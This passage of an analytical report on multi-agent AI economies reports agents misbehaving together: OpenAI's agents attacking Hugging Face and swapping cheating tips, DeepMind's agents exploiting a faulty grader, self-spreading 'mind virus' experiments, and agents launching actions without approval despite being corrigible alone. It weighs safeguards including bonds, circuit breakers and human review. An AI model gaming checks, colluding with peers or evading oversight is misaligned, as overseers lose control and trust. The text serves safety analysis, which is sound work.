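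Unsecured separation is also a weak baseline for policy. Sceptics who want to keep agents in silos have to account for the work of enforcing them, and proponents of connecting agents can't assume that today's silos work. The incidents don't show that isolation is impossible, because OpenAI had failed to secure it and has since said it is strengthening it. But the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. Anderson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs.

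### How contagious is misbehaviour?

Anderson argues that the Hugging Face attack reveals a risk that safety researchers underestimate. Agents can start to misbehave because of their situation, and when one does, others in the same situation are likely to follow. Anderson calls the result a "sudden turn" by a large group of agents. Many safety researchers worry about a model that pursues a fixed bad goal everywhere, but evidence that a model has no such goal wouldn't rule out a sudden turn.

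He describes two ways it could happen. Agents could influence one another, as seems to have happened in the Hugging Face attack, where some justified continuing with "peers doing it". Or something in their shared surroundings, such as a website or a company's code, could set off the same misbehaviour in all of them at once. Both may have contributed in DeepMind's experiment, where the faulty grader was part of the surroundings and the library let agents influence one another.

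*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring answer about influence between agents. The researchers define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on. They placed one in the instructions of one of six agents sharing a coding project. Two of the ideas were fairly harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and two were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. To make the ideas spread, the researchers had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and kept the versions that converted the most agents.

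An agent counted as infected only if it clearly advocated the idea in its memory file at the end. The whale idea spread well among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they began planning a project to preserve whale sounds. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could contact only one other, the idea usually spread no further. Agents with no task of their own were easier to infect.

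Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas, or mind viruses, to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a "real but currently limited risk".

A short warning worked well here, while DeepMind's warning against cheating failed, probably because the cheat was useful. An agent gains nothing for its own task by becoming devoted to whales, so it loses nothing by heeding the warning. In DeepMind's experiment, an agent that refused to use the grader's flaw lost problems to agents that used it, and could see that nobody was punishing them. If this explanation is right, warnings should work well against propaganda and much less well against shortcuts that help agents with their tasks. But the two experiments used different models and measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

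Anderson accepts that Papadopoulos and colleagues found this kind of spread easy to prevent, but he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. Their procedure selected ideas that spread well in a small test, and the ideas that catch on in a large working group may be quite different. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that models which start out mostly benign could develop widespread dangerous motivations while in use, and that this is the most plausible way for them to become consistently hostile in the near future. Companies that assess a model only before release would miss this change.

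The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of contagion than its size suggests. The 1,200 agents in contact were at most 6% of those that OpenAI ran, assuming "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Anderson thinks they probably wouldn't have found one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the other agents' example may have given them an excuse more than a motive. This could also explain why investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. In DeepMind's case, 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw in the grader protested.

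The test conditions were unusual too. Forlini reports that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that OpenAI gave some agents far more computing power for reasoning than its customers get. Anderson reports that OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring systems for the tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Ordinary booking agents wouldn't work under such conditions, but one possible cause could affect them as well. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents, and companies want agents with that training for large projects.

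Anderson also predicts that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to develop more ambitious goals than their members started with. Agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, since an agent can often achieve a modest goal alone. Goals that make agents seek influence might therefore spread further than others. The argument is plausible, but Anderson acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents seem to have sought help mainly when they got stuck, which fits the theory. But even when hundreds of agents were attacking another company, the group's aim was still to do well on the test.

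## How open should the agent economy be, and who should control access?

OpenAI's agents swapped tips on a German wiki without permission, so contact between agents won't always follow anyone's plan. Companies and governments can still influence it. They have four main options, which differ in who decides which agents may deal with one another:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Best case | Main weakness |
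|---|---|---|---|
| Open web of agents | Each agent's owner | Sellers can enter freely and users can switch easily | Nobody can vouch for strangers or expel cheats |
| Walled garden | The platform's owner | The platform screens agents and pays for their mistakes | The platform can overcharge and shut out competitors |
| Sandbox economy with gates | Whoever runs the gates | A crash among agents does little harm to people | Any gate that lets value out can let harm out too |
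| Limits on group size | A company or regulator | A failure reaches only a few agents | Small groups can still do harm, and owners can evade the limit |

### An open web or walled gardens?

On an open web, a new ferry company could put its agent online and take bookings the same day, without asking a platform's permission or paying it a commission. Travellers could change assistants without losing access to any seller. Newcomers could also undercut a cartel, which is harder if a platform admits only the cartel's members as sellers.

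A traveller's assistant may not be able to tell whether a ferry company exists. Good reviews don't prove much, because one agent can register under many names and praise itself, which is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Some people may have good reasons to run that many agents, but recommendations from one person's agents shouldn't count as separate opinions.

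Agents also seem to be poor at spotting liars. The same report cites a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games. When competent humans play, the two sides win about equally often. The result is only a rough guide to commerce, where an assistant can sometimes check a company register.

The owner of a walled garden could check that the ferry company is real, remove it if it cheats, and refund travellers. A platform that refunds victims of fraud has a strong reason to screen companies well. It also receives complaints from many customers, so it might catch a fake award that no single assistant would question.

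Whether a walled garden's screening is worth paying for depends on the fee. Suppose fraud costs travellers 4% of their spending on an open web and 1% in a walled garden. The screening is worth a fee of up to 3% of their spending, but a platform with no serious competitor might charge 10%. It might also rank its own products first or sell the top places. An open web wouldn't completely remove this power over rankings, because agents would still need a search service to find one another, and the owner of that service could also sell the top places.

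### Can agents get into closed services anyway?

The choice between open and closed may matter less if agents can connect closed services anyway. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) argue that agents will make almost any two digital services work together, whether or not their owners agree. They reason that agents can cheaply write software to translate one service's data into another's format, and can use a website as a person does. For example, a travel site might offer no way to export past bookings, but an agent could log in, read them and copy them to a competitor's site.

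Agents have become much better at using websites. The best score on WebArena, a test of website tasks, rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. But using a website is easier than getting past an owner who is trying to keep agents out. Marro and Torr acknowledge that owners are fighting back. Cloudflare, for example, has a tool that sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense.

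They also warn that control could move from the websites to the assistants. If most travellers used one company's assistant, hotels would have to accept that company's terms, and the company could favour hotels that paid it.

Marro and Torr agree that agents should respect the fees and usage limits that services set. This weakens their claim that closed services can't stay closed, because a service could set the fee so high that no agent would pay it. Their argument is strongest for people moving their own data, which needs only a few visits, and weaker for agents that trade on a site every day.

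### The Amazon cases

US courts have only partly settled whether an agent may legally enter a website. In the main case, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). In March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon and barred the assistant from its site.

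The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The court held that Amazon would probably lose under both because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice".

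The court's reasoning depends on how Comet works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the browser runs on the shopper's own computer and loads Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that visits Amazon from its maker's servers, and Retail Insight Network notes that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it.

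The ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter, since Amazon can still set terms of use. In September the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon turned to contract law. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 21 September 2026).

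Amazon said it blocked Muse because the agent didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, which would be a security concern. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised product suggestions, which is at least partly a commercial concern. When a gatekeeper screens agents, outsiders can't easily tell how much it is protecting customers rather than its own sales.

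### From one company to the open internet

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, describes who can fix problems as agents move into more open settings. It distinguishes three settings: a single organisation that runs every agent, a shared platform with common rules, and the open internet.

One of its examples is a coffee order. A buyer's agent sends the quantity "18" and the date "03-07-2026", meaning 18 bags on 7 March. The supplier's agent reads this as 18 crates on 3 July. Neither agent notices the mismatch, because the message is in the correct format.

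If one company owns both agents, it can change them, test them together and stop them. Companies on a shared platform can't inspect each other's agents, but they can agree on what "18" means, test their agents jointly, allow a cooling-off period before an order becomes binding, and set up a process for disputes.

On the open internet, nobody can make the buyer and supplier agree on anything. Each can only restrict its own agent, for example by limiting its spending or barring it from dealing with unverified strangers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises treating every stranger's agent as potentially hostile. The safest agents have narrow tasks and few powers, but an agent that can only quote catalogue prices can't do much of the bargaining that makes an open economy attractive.

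Other protections, such as a reliable way to identify agents, require people to build something together. Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites, solved a similar problem for the web. According to the Australian framework, no such issuer exists for agents, and no single party has the authority or funding to create one. The framework calls gaps like this collective action problems but leaves governments to decide what to do about them.

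The members of a shared platform can write its rules together instead of leaving them to one company. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks got better at detecting fraud by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data. Shared control works well when members want the same thing. Hotels that jointly ran a booking platform might use it to stop fraud, but they might also use it to keep prices high or exclude new hotels.

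According to the framework, a company chooses its setting by deciding where to use agents, but a customer-service agent built for people may end up talking to customers' agents, which puts it in a more open setting than its owner planned. Amazon, for example, didn't choose to deal with Muse. Companies therefore need some way to keep agents out if they are to have much control over their setting.

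### Why a useful sandbox leaks

A sandbox economy would let agents trade fairly freely with one another but control what passes between them and the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think this could limit the damage if, say, the agents' markets crashed. But they say a completely sealed sandbox "would be useless". To help a traveller, for example, an agent must be able to book a real room, which means it could also book the wrong one.

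The leakage problem is that every channel that gives the agent economy value is also a way for harm to get out. Money is probably the easiest channel to control. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money. If the currency collapsed, a limit on daily exchanges would slow the losses. But the limit wouldn't stop an agent from giving a traveller the wrong train time or publishing a harmful skill, since neither involves a payment.

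A gate therefore has to tell good actions from bad ones. Suppose agents place 10,000 orders a day with human businesses. Of these, 9,900 are worth $20 each to the people involved, and the other 100 each do $1,000 of harm. The table compares three gates with having none:

| Gate | Good orders let through | Harmful orders let through | Net value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 100 | $98,000 |
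| Stops 90% of harmful orders and 10% of good ones | 8,910 | 10 | $168,200 |
| Stops 90% of harmful orders and 60% of good ones | 3,960 | 10 | $69,200 |
| Stops everything | 0 | 0 | $0 |

A gate that stops 90% of the harm is worth having here only if it blocks fewer than about 45% of the good orders. This calculation changes if harm can spread after it gets through. With a self-spreading prompt or a dangerous skill that anyone can copy, the ten harmful orders that get through might do as much damage as all 100 would have done without the gate.

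The right access rules will also differ between industries. Tomašev and colleagues expect that riskier sectors may require agents to pass tests in a sealed sandbox before gaining access, while others may not. Such tests would catch some faulty agents early. They would be less useful against problems that arise only when an agent interacts with unfamiliar agents, because the sandbox won't contain those same agents.

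### Why nobody can set permeability alone

Even if everyone agreed on the best way to control access, somebody would have to make businesses use it. How permeable the boundary is between the agent economy and the human one depends on many separate decisions, such as whether a bank lets agents make payments or a hotel accepts their bookings. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that no single actor controls the result, and that changing it requires solving a collective action problem.

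Here is an invented case. Ten travel platforms each have a gate that checks agents' orders but slows them down. A platform that drops its gate gains $100,000 a year in extra business. It also adds $200,000 a year to the expected cost of a crisis, which all ten platforms share equally, so each of them loses $20,000. One platform's yearly result depends on what the others do:

| | The other nine keep their gates | The other nine drop their gates |
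|---|---|---|
| It keeps its gate | $0 | −$180,000 |
| It drops its gate | +$80,000 | −$100,000 |

Each platform is $80,000 better off if it drops its gate, whatever the others do. But if all ten drop their gates, each loses $100,000 a year, and they would have been better off if they had all kept them.

The hotels in the earlier pricing example could solve the same kind of problem by responding to one another's price cuts, and the platforms might manage this too. If all the platforms could see when one dropped its gate, and would then drop their own for good, the formula for cartels implies that the gates could last, provided each platform valued next year's profit at least 44% as much as this year's. Most businesses are that patient. But a gate is harder to observe than a price, because a platform could keep its checks in name while letting almost everything through.

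An agreement among the platforms also wouldn't protect people who don't own a platform. If more than half of a crisis's cost fell on them, all ten platforms would profit from dropping their gates together. A government would then have to require the gates, and platforms might still move their business to a country that didn't.

### Would smaller groups be safer?

Another option is to limit how many agents can work together. A network of 100 connected agents has 4,950 possible pairs. Splitting it into ten separate groups of ten leaves 450, and an error that starts in one group can reach at most nine other agents. But this protection is fragile, because a single agent that belongs to two groups reconnects them.

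A company can set such limits for its own agents. The Australian framework recommends capping the number of agents, their spending and their computing resources to contain any that start copying themselves. Limits across a whole economy would be much harder to enforce. If each owner may run ten agents, someone who wants 1,000 can register under 100 names, so enforcing the limit would require a reliable identity system, which an open web lacks.

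Companies may sometimes want smaller groups of agents. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) reports that research from NTT Research and Harvard found that groups perform best within a certain range of sizes. Thomson Reuters describes a test in which agents had to identify the French flag. A group of 16 could do so, but a group of 64 split into camps, with some insisting the flag was France's and others Peru's. One explanation is that agents in a large group mostly hear from those that agree with them.

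This is evidence about performance, not safety, and it depends on the task. A strict limit could also rule out projects as large as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Size limits also reduce only some of the risks. They should limit the damage from cascading failures and the number of agents that can copy a cheat. But two skills can be enough for a dangerous combination, and three copies of Claude were enough for sabotage. In markets, small groups could make collusion easier, because a cartel needs fewer members to agree and newcomers can't join to undercut it.

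### Do gatekeepers lower risk or concentrate it?

Supporters of walled gardens and of an open web mostly accept that strangers' agents can be dangerous. They disagree about whether one powerful gatekeeper or many separate checks would be safer.

Suppose a malicious agent tries to cheat 100 hotels. If each hotel does its own screening and misses the agent 5% of the time, the agent cheats five hotels on average. If one professional gatekeeper screens for all the hotels, it might miss the agent only 1% of the time, but a miss would let the agent into every hotel. The average falls from five hotels to one, but the chance that the agent cheats all 100 rises from almost zero to 1%.

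The gatekeeper is the better choice unless cheating all 100 hotels at once is more than five times as bad as cheating 100 hotels at different times. Small frauds probably aren't that much worse when they happen at once, because the gatekeeper can refund everyone. A prompt injection that makes every hotel cancel its bookings on the same night might be, since travellers would have nowhere else to go. The gatekeeper can also cause the failure, like the manager agents whose errors spread widely in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

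Several gatekeepers could give most of the benefit with less of the danger. If five gatekeepers each screened for 20 hotels and still missed the agent 1% of the time, it would cheat one hotel on average, as before. But it would get past all five only about once in ten billion attempts, provided their mistakes were independent. That independence is doubtful, because the gatekeepers might all screen with the same model. Competition would also keep fees down, but smaller gatekeepers might have less to spend on screening.

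### Can access be narrowed later?

People who want to open the agent economy quickly can argue that companies will restrict access if problems appear. For example, Amazon blocked Muse within days of customers starting to use it on the site, and eBay changed its user agreement to ban outside shopping agents.

But these companies had little to lose. Agents still handle very few online purchases, and Amazon's customers can shop for themselves. A hotel that took 40% of its bookings from agents would find it much harder to block them, especially if it had closed its phone line. It would also be reluctant to block them before its competitors did, because the agents would send their travellers to those competitors.

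*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that shared protections, such as a way to halt activity across many platforms, will be cheaper to build while the open economy is still forming, and may be expensive or impossible to add later. The paper supports this prediction with reasoning more than with evidence, but the reasoning is fairly good. For example, once thousands of companies have built agents that don't prove their identity, a new rule requiring proof would break all of those agents at once.

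Starting with walled gardens and planning to open them later is also risky, because closed arrangements can become permanent. Marro and Torr argue that regulation is slow, and that the dominant platforms may have strengthened their position by the time new rules apply.

Still, governments have more experience opening closed systems than closing open ones that businesses depend on. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose technical details that competitors needed to connect to its software, and EU law now requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones. Orders like these can take years, but customers can keep using the closed service in the meantime. If a government had to restrict agents during a crisis, it would have much less time, and every business that relied on them would immediately have to find another way to operate.

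## Which safeguards have been proposed, and would they work?

Gatekeepers can decide which agents may enter a market, but they also need ways to prevent harm among the agents they admit. Tomašev and colleagues, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose 27 measures in four layers:

- **Market design** covers the rules agents trade under, such as identity checks, bonds and automatic halts.
- **Baseline safety** covers what each agent must demonstrate before it enters, for example that authorised people can stop it.
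- **Monitoring** covers the people and software that watch the whole market for trouble.
- **Regulation** covers law, insurance and standards from outside the market.

Each layer is meant to catch what the others miss. If each of four layers stops 90% of harmful events, and their mistakes are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But suppose 1% of harmful events involve a weakness that every layer shares, perhaps because the agents and their monitors run on the same model. Then at least one in 100 gets through. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on the layers having largely unrelated weaknesses, and that many of the measures don't yet exist in finished form.

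Seven of the measures bear most directly on failures that spread, abilities nobody approved, and misbehaviour in concert:

| Measure | Main risk it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to a legal owner | Misbehaviour in concert | Technical standards exist, but don't verify owners |
| Reputation | Misbehaviour in concert | Economic theory and a small simulation |
| Forfeitable bonds | Misbehaviour in concert | Economic theory and a small simulation of penalties |
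| Charges for harm to others | Failures that spread, especially overload | Simple fees exist, such as for crawling websites |
| Limits on a group's abilities | Abilities nobody approved | Mostly proposals |
| Circuit breakers | Failures that spread | Long use in financial markets, little with AI agents |
| Traceable records | All three, after the event | Logs are common within companies but not across them |

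### Who owns an agent, and what did it do?

Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have an unforgeable identifier, listed in a central register and linked to a verified legal owner. The owner would also be responsible for any agents that agent creates. A market could then ban a dishonest owner instead of just one of their agents, and count recommendations from one owner's 88 agents as a single opinion.

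Part of this already exists. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain (a public transaction record shared by many computers), has registers for agents' identities, reviews and supporting proofs. But *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that it identifies only the agent, not an accountable person or company. Even a verified owner may have no money or be beyond the reach of the victim's courts. The register would also be a single point of failure, because whoever controlled it could exclude competitors.

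One proposed safeguard is a log of what each agent did. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry would make the later codes wrong. If four agents repeated the wrong time for the last train, investigators could use the log to see that all four had relied on the railway's agent. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a good log might have shortened that delay.

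The log would show that the railway's agent misread the timetable and that the traveller's assistant then booked a flight without checking, but not how much each mistake was to blame. Tomašev and colleagues note that tracing an outcome to its causes is hard even with a single agent. Useful logs also have to include the agents' instructions and tool use, which companies may not want competitors to see.

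### When is a good reputation worth keeping?

Reputation gives an agent a reason to behave if customers avoid agents with bad records. Gatta and colleagues model when this reason is strong enough to deter cheating. In their main example, an agent earns 6 cents in fees on each dollar it handles, but by cheating it could take 70 cents of each dollar currently in its care.

Suppose the agent values a dollar in the next period at 95 cents today. If its business stays steady, the value of all its fees, per dollar handled each period, is

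6 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 120 cents

That is more than 70 cents, so honesty is more profitable. If it values next period's dollar at only 90 cents, the fees are worth 60 cents and cheating becomes more profitable.

These sums hold only if a cheat loses its business for good. If it can return under a new name and regain half of its business in the next period, even the more patient agent gets at least 70 + 0.95 × 60 = 127 cents from cheating, so reputation depends on agents keeping the same identity.

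A better reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because customers trust the agent with more money. In the model, cheating is profitable in fewer situations when the agent loses its entire track record than when it keeps a long record with a lower score. This result is theoretical and the figures are illustrative, but it suggests that a market should do more than average a serious breach into thousands of old reviews.

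### How large must a bond be?

A bond is money that an agent deposits before taking on a risky task and forfeits if it breaks the rules. Suppose an agent gains 100 from a breach if nobody detects it, and otherwise gains nothing and loses its bond. With a 20% chance of detection, the average gain from a breach is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × bond

The expected gain from the breach is zero when the bond is 400, so the bond must exceed 400 to deter it. More generally, if the chance of detection is p, the bond must exceed 100 × (1 − p) ÷ p.

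| Chance of detection | Bond must exceed | Average gain from a breach with a bond of 400 | Average gain if the owner can pay only 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 150 | −100 | 0 |
| 20% | 400 | 0 | +50 |
| 10% | 900 | +50 | +75 |
| 5% | 1,900 | +75 | +87.50 |
| 1% | 9,900 | +95 | +97.50 |

If the chance of detecting misconduct halves, the bond needed to deter it more than doubles. Bonds are therefore a poor defence against conduct that is hard to detect, such as two hotels' agents keeping prices high without exchanging messages.

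If an owner can pay only 150, the market can refuse the agent, accept a bond that doesn't deter it, or raise the chance of detection above 40%. Refusal would exclude some of the small newcomers that an open economy is supposed to help. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing agent economies, would require an honest agent taking on a high-risk $100,000 task to lock up about $376,000 until it finished. A variant would require $324,000. Locking up that sum would cost an estimated $89 or so a day, so a small firm's main difficulty would be finding the capital.

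*AgentCity* suggests that small agents could pool their bonds. But if ten agents contribute equally to a bond of 400, a cheat that is caught loses only 40 of its own money. With a 20% chance of detection, a breach is then worth 80 − 8 = 72 on average, unless the other nine supervise the cheat or make it repay them.

Larger bonds also cost honest agents more when they are wrongly penalised. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an independent AI overseer should decide whether an agent forfeits its bond. If the overseer wrongly penalises 1% of honest tasks, a bond of 400 costs honest agents an average of 4 per task, while a bond of 9,900 costs them 99, almost as much as a cheat could gain. Improving detection would usually be better than continuing to raise the bond.

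In Gatta and colleagues' model, locking up more money in a bond also makes honest business less profitable, so agents put less effort into the quality of their work. The researchers recommend the smallest bond that deters cheating. Other proposals leave important details open. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) leaves the right size of forfeits to future research, and *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) ties an agent's spending limit to tests of its robustness but doesn't design the enforcement in detail.

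Bonds do little to prevent honest errors directly, because an agent that misreads a timetable isn't weighing a gain against a penalty. Its owner might test it more carefully, though, if money is at stake.

### Penalties and mediators in a simulated market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares several safeguards in a simulated market. The market began with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each instructed to care only about its own gain. Each agent could produce one of three goods and benefited from consuming the other two, so it had to trade, but it could also take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 agents programmed to cheat, bringing the total to 34.

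| Safeguard | How it worked | Average total gain per honest agent | Change from no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | A neutral program carried out the swap if both sides agreed to use it | 1,556 | +29% |
| Choice of partners | Agents saw reputation scores and could replace partners | 1,352 | +12% |
| Fines and suspension | An automatic regulator warned, fined and then suspended agents | 1,288 | +7% |
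| None | Agents could only talk and remember past trades | 1,209 | – |
| Penalty contracts | An agent that broke a signed contract paid its partner 6 | 1,130 | −7% |
| Reputation scores | Everyone saw each agent's score | 1,105 | −9% |
| Complaints | Victims paid 1 to complain, and guilty agents paid 5 | 852 | −30% |
| Private punishment | An agent could pay 1 to make another lose 3 | 685 | −43% |

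The mediator was free, took one step to use, and made cheating impossible when both sides chose it. Penalty contracts took several steps, and agents often rejected them or let them expire. Agents made only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without any safeguard. Few agents used the complaints system, partly because they had to pay a fee and risked a fine if their complaint failed.

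These rankings come from one run each and could easily change. When Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheats in the mediator's market with ones that used a language model, honest agents' gains fell by 13.3% in the worst case but rose by 14% in another. They think the cheats in the second case accidentally helped trade, but the difference could also be partly chance. Even without a safeguard, honest agents gained 89% as much in the last 50 rounds as in the first 50, probably because they remembered who had cheated them.

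A mediator works best when a program can tell whether both sides have delivered. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, similarly holds a customer's payment for a job until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. For open-ended work, such as a market report, Tomašev and colleagues suggest an AI judge, which would need protection from manipulation. However, a mediator of this kind doesn't protect third parties, because it would complete a cartel's sales as reliably as anyone else's.

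### Charges for harm to others

Markets could also charge agents for the burdens they put on others. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents search. Near-copies of existing entries make everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so an agent would pay a high fee to add an entry that was 95% redundant and a low fee to add one that was new and verifiable.

This fee could discourage useful checks. If a second agent confirmed the departure time in the railway's official timetable, its entry would be almost identical to the first. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that the fee would need a separate way to estimate the value of information in each setting.

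They also suggest a very small tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades. At a tenth of a cent per message, a traveller's assistant that sent 200 messages would pay 20 cents, while the agents that sent 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's test would have paid $2,400. The tax would reduce overload, but it would also fall on harmless messages and could prevent trades worth less than a cent.

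### Limits on what a group can do

Tomašev and colleagues would divide the market into compartments to make unapproved abilities less likely. An agent that runs code couldn't directly call one that holds private data, but would have to send its request through a monitored gateway. Each agent would have only the permissions its registered role required. In the earlier hotel example, a gateway might stop an assistant from combining a booking lookup with a service that makes calls in any voice.

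The gateway helps only if somebody has put those two services in different compartments, and it also slows down useful combinations. Ten compartments require rules for 45 pairs, and rules about pairs miss dangers that arise only when three abilities are combined.

A second set of limits would apply when monitors saw signs that a group's abilities were increasing rapidly, such as agents creating many new agents or suddenly doing much better on test tasks. The market could then isolate the group, cut its computing power or switch off tools that let agents modify themselves. But a sudden improvement can come from cheating, as with DeepMind's maths agents, or from a useful discovery, and halting every group that suddenly improved would lose many of the benefits of connecting agents.

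### When should a market stop?

A circuit breaker slows or halts activity automatically when a danger signal passes a set level. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for sudden rises in transactions, a group that takes an unusual share of resources, and a burst of new tools. The response might escalate from slowing a few very active agents to pausing everything non-essential until investigators found the cause.

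Suppose an error starts with one agent and the number affected doubles every minute. A circuit breaker that acts as soon as about 1,000 agents are affected stops the error after ten minutes. If it acts five minutes later, the error reaches almost 33,000 agents. Automatic halts are therefore valuable even when people would make better decisions, because people may decide too late.

Stopping agents can also cause harm. If an assistant is halted after cancelling a traveller's flight but before booking a new one, the traveller has no flight. Agents need safe stopping points, and the market has to keep track of any work they have passed to others. Tomašev and colleagues ask for both, along with a procedure for restarting. They also want some of the danger levels to vary and stay secret, so that agents don't adapt to them.

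The five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash is encouraging, but one exchange controlled that market. There is less evidence from agent markets. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) added protective agents to simulated markets. These agents improved the results but still failed in harder conditions.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

A halt is much easier to enforce if the agents accept it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that certifying each agent as corrigible may not be enough.

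In one simple model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action is good, it has a reason to wait, because the person will probably block a bad action.

Now suppose a firm has two agents, each able to launch one advertising campaign, and a manager who oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, but is very uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, the firm gets 40% of the first one's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly. The first agent expects these results:

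| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. If the second agent launches, the first prefers to launch too, because launching is worth −0.10 and waiting −0.18. Waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to do harm. The second agent reasons in a similar way. The only stable outcome is that both launch without asking, although each would have waited on its own.

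The paper's formula implies that the problem covers a wider range of values than the example, where the difference is only 0.01. With the same split and the same uncertainty, it is stable for both agents to launch whenever each values its own campaign at between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's at the same amount below zero. An agent by itself would wait throughout that range.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that each accept correction alone will also accept it together if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. Designers could try to approximate this condition, for example by giving each campaign its own budget so that neither affects the other.

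An earlier version of the paper gives an example with two owners, both countries, whose AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act. But if a system expects the other to act, it can expect its country to get 3 if it acts too and 2 if it waits. Agrawal and colleagues point out that both waiting and both acting are stable, so the outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do.

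The formal results cover two agents that choose at the same moment and can't communicate, and the paper includes no tests of real language models. The advertising agents can also override the manager. If the firm's advertising system blocked unapproved campaigns, it wouldn't matter whether the agents chose to wait. A single company can build such a system, but in an open economy, agents belonging to strangers may not share a system that could block them all.

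A related proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets an upper limit on the chance of failure when an agent creates sub-agents that must also accept shutdown. It does not cover the independent agents that the agent meets in a market.

### Can people approve the important decisions?

Human approval is an obvious safeguard for large payments or irreversible actions, but checking everything would take a lot of people. If agents place 10,000 orders a day and each check takes two minutes, the checks would take 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. A million orders a day would need more than 4,000 people.

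Software could choose which orders human reviewers see. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are harmful, and the software flags 300 orders, including 90 of the harmful ones. People could check the flagged orders in ten hours, but the other ten harmful orders would go through unseen. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human attention. Busy reviewers may also start approving orders without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a very capable group of agents might overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers.

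They suggest using weaker AI systems to help watch stronger ones, though they say researchers need to better understand how safe this is. They also want several independent overseers with authority to intervene, which DeepMind's whistleblowing agents lacked.

### Why careful agents may lose business

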